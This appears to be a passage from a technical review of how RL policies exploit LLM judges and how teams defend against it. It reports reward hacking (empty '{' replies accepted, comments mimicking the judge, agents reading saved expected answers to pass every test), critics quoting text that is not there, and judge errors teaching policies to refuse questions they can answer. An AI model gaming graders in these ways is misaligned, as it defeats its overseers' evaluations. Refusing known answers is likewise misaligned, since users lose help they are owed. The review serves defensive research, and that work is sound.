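Choosing a judge by its accuracy on normal answers can favour one that is easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a model fine-tuned to check maths answers, scored 97.9% on the policy's normal answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Yet policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

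Blocking a single flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. When the team repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the flaw exploited first, the model began exploiting another flaw only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure is also a poor guide to what happens after the first flaw has spread. Once most answers in a group contain that flaw, the group's average score approaches the judge's acceptance rate for it, and only a flaw that the judge accepts more often can still earn a positive advantage. In three of four runs where the more frequent flaw dominated at first, the other had replaced it by step 300. A team would therefore need to repeat the audit during training.

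The forecasts come from one small policy that the researchers had taught to write the flaws. Without that preparation, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. The audit also covers only flaws already listed, so it would miss most of the fluent but miscalculated solutions in Wang's experiments.

### Tuning a judge on too few cases

Teams often adjust a judge's prompt until its verdicts match a small set of human labels. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated software quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, it matched senior engineers' scores on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the labels. Since the 54 include the original 15, the judge probably matched about 41% of the other 39.

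Some of the drop may be due to the labels, because a model tuned to imitate the engineers scored those 39 directories. But even without tuning, 15 cases would be too few to estimate the match rate precisely, since 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

On the full set, four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions brought no improvement. Agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories, when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. These experiments changed prompts, not model weights, but the same inflated agreement could mislead a team choosing a training judge. The team can guard against this by measuring agreement on labelled cases that nobody has used for tuning.

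### Reference answers and negative examples

A reference answer makes judging easier, but it doesn't close every loophole. All seven judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* were given a reference answer, yet six still accepted at least one kind of empty reply on roughly 10% of problems or more. One of the six, the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems. It did so even though its prompt left out the question, a change that had substantially reduced such errors in earlier tests by Zhao and colleagues.

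A more direct remedy is to train the judge on bad answers. Zhao and colleagues added truncated model solutions to their judges' training data as examples of wrong answers. The resulting judges resisted empty replies and still did well on standard tests. Small judges can resist such replies too. xVerify-0.5B-I, a verifier with half a billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 flaws on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

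However, fine-tuning can also make a judge easier to exploit, as R1-Distill-Verifier shows. Negative examples probably protect best against errors that resemble them. For example, a judge that has learned to reject unfinished solutions may still accept a complete one with an arithmetic error.

### Juries and inherited refusals

Combining several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Zhou's panel of three didn't stop exploitation, because the judges came to accept the same wrong answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that judges also reject the same correct answers, and that this can teach a policy to refuse a whole category of questions.

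Yue and Vance trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in 814 runs. The policies answered short factual questions or said "I don't know", earning a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". At its default cutoff, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter cutoffs, including one at which the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

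With this strict judge, Llama stopped naming the capitals of former states such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. Before training, it knew 187 of 270 test capitals, none of which appeared in training. Afterwards it refused to name 98% of those 187, although it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it still knew most of the answers.

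Very few verdicts caused this. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct for the Roman Republic, but the strict cutoff was above 0.98.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance trained the policies on a fixed list of verdicts copied from another judge and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers.

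| Correct answers rejected | Known former capitals Llama refused | Known former capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

The effect does not depend on an unusually strict cutoff. When the grader accepted as many answers as the real answer key did, changing the same 12 verdicts raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

A majority vote of five judges from different developers, with the same strictness, did not prevent the refusals. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Voting removes errors that judges make independently, but these judges often made the same errors. In a comparison of four judges, 76% to 88% of the correct answers that any one judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of the other three.

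The policy can also exaggerate a difference in how its judge treats two kinds of question. The judge OLMo-2-13B rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

Overall accuracy and refusal rates don't reveal the problem. Policies trained with judges refused 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same overall refusal rate. Training with judges concentrated these refusals in a few categories. Another such category was questions about which country a place is in. After training with judges, Llama refused 83% of the questions of this kind that it had reliably answered before, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after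 training with the answer key.

A judge's errors about individual answers hardly carry over to new questions. On training questions, judges rewarded their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Correct verdicts didn't carry over much either, and a better grader's knowledge corrected only about one answer per 100 new questions. A policy can apply what it learned to a new question only if it recognises the kind of question or can reuse a form of answer. This would explain why stock phrases and false claims of authority, which fit any question, are such effective exploits.

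Neither policy refused questions about capitals it knew when the judge was better informed, whether that judge was the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Qwen3.5-9B with access to the reference answer. A cheaper option uses no judge. The untrained policy answers each training question 32 times, and if at least 20 answers agree, that answer becomes the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward.

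This vote worked almost as well as the answer key, scoring an average of 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale, and the policies refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former capitals that they could answer. The vote did worse with Qwen on TriviaQA, where the policy often repeated the same wrong answer. Raising the required agreement to 27 of 32 solved this, but choosing the right threshold requires some labelled questions.

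Yue and Vance recommend two checks. Before training, a team should have the judge score the answers the policy gives most consistently, and count the rejections for each kind of question. After training, the team should count refusals by kind of question. These experiments covered only short factual answers, and in one attempt on a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories. It is therefore unclear whether biographies or advice would show the same effect.

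### Giving the judge a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to help a weak judge by training the policy to point out errors in its own solutions. The policy first acts as a solver and writes a solution to a maths problem. Given a different prompt, it then acts as a critic and argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

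Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and at 72.6% with the same judge but no critic. Training with the correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, while without a critic the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate and the policy's results declined. This stability matters because a team without correct answers cannot tell when such a decline begins.

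The policy trained without a critic learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. With debate, the policy's solutions no longer contained these comments, but they still skipped steps.

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the team weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic often quoted text that was not in the solution. Letting the solver write a rebuttal made the weakened judge more reliable and the policy more accurate.

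Debate also slows training, because only half of each batch trains the solver and the team had to use a quarter of the usual learning rate. Critics that the team didn't train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues discuss, critics learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Both studies used maths problems, where a critic can point to a definite error. In a dispute over tone or relevance, a weak judge would find it harder to tell a valid objection from one that is merely persuasive.

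### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty limits improvement as well as exploitation. Yue and Vance used one throughout their main runs, and the policies still learned to refuse questions about former capitals. Removing the penalty made training less stable. Between 22% and 94% of the policies' answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge. The penalty therefore helps prevent general damage, but a few biased verdicts can still change how a policy treats one category of question.

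Early stopping can keep a policy's initial gains, but the team has to judge when accuracy peaked from a noisy measure. If a policy answers 60% of 200 held-out questions correctly, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall of two points could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is 1.1 points. A team can also save regular checkpoints and choose among them later, when it has more labels.

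### Refreshing the judge on new answers

As a policy changes, it writes answers that its judge has never seen, so teams sometimes update the judge during training. WebRL, a method for training models to use websites, keeps retraining its reward model on the policy's latest attempts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) credits this with reducing the mismatch that policies exploit, but describes keeping a judge reliable during prolonged training as an open problem.

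*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the reward model and adds penalties for reward hacking. A second language model reads the policy's recent answers, focusing on those with a positive advantage because training reinforces them. When it finds a new form of reward hacking, it writes a criterion for penalising that behaviour. A judge checks later answers against the active penalties. Each round adds at most one penalty and drops those that the policy no longer triggers.

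A model that proposes penalties during training can respond to exploits that nobody listed beforehand, but it must first detect them, and it may miss the same errors as the judge. Dropping a penalty is also risky, because the policy may then resume the penalised behaviour. A team could check for this by occasionally testing the policy against penalties it has removed from the reward.

Updating a judge without outside information can fail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which rewards generated by the model itself often failed to produce a reliable judge, and human preference data remained necessary. It also warns that a policy and its judge can adapt to each other until they converge on a less visible form of reward hacking. The judge's scores would then look stable even though the answers had become worse.

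### Checks that never give reward

A held-out check can reveal exploitation of the judge, provided it measures something the policy isn't learning to exploit. Liu and colleagues' held-out judge, for example, missed deceptive refusals when the training judges had learned to reason by copying it.

A held-out judge from the same model family as the training judge carries a similar risk. Models in one family often share training data and methods, so they are likely to misjudge some of the same answers. If a policy learns to write 100 wrong answers that the training judge accepts, and the held-out judge also accepts 80 of them, the gap between the two scores reveals only 20 of the 100 errors.

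Choosing a judge from another model family helps only if that judge makes different errors. In Zhou's experiment with a Qwen policy, Gemma accepted more of the wrong answers than a larger Qwen judge did. Exact answers or human labels are safer where a team can get them. Even a few hundred human labels would be valuable if people concentrated on answers that the training judge had recently begun to reward.

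The check must also be inaccessible to the policy. In Wahi's early tests, agents found saved results containing the expected answers and passed all 47 cases. Without access to those files, they passed 68.1%. A faulty case that no honest agent could pass exposed the cheating. Wahi now deliberately includes such cases, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. He also fixes the held-out cases at the start and reports only the overall pass rate during optimisation, because detailed feedback would let the optimiser adapt to those cases.

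### What the grader is shown

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. One is that automated graders should not have access to this reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

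Leaving a policy's reasoning out of the reward is meant to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. Suppose a policy writes that it will fake a test result and then does so. If the grader lowers the reward because of that sentence, the policy can recover the reward by dropping the sentence and still faking the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes models as easier to monitor when they state their intention to cheat.

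Hiding the policy's reasoning from the grader removes some of the best evidence of cheating. In 2025, OpenAI tested a monitor that could read a model's reasoning, actions and final outputs on programming tasks, and found it very good at catching attempts to subvert the tests. A grader that sees only the final code may accept a solution that a reader of the reasoning would reject. If a team wants to monitor the policy's reasoning, this restriction also rules out methods such as FARCA, which reward separate claims in that reasoning.

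A team can reduce this problem by having a separate monitor read the model's reasoning without affecting the reward. If the monitor finds an exploit, the team can repair the test or the grader. Restarting training until the monitor finds nothing still selects for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag, but this puts much less pressure on the reasoning than scoring it for every answer.

The rule is hard to follow in a large training system. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs in which OpenAI had mistakenly shown its graders the reasoning. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake at Anthropic,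 where a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.
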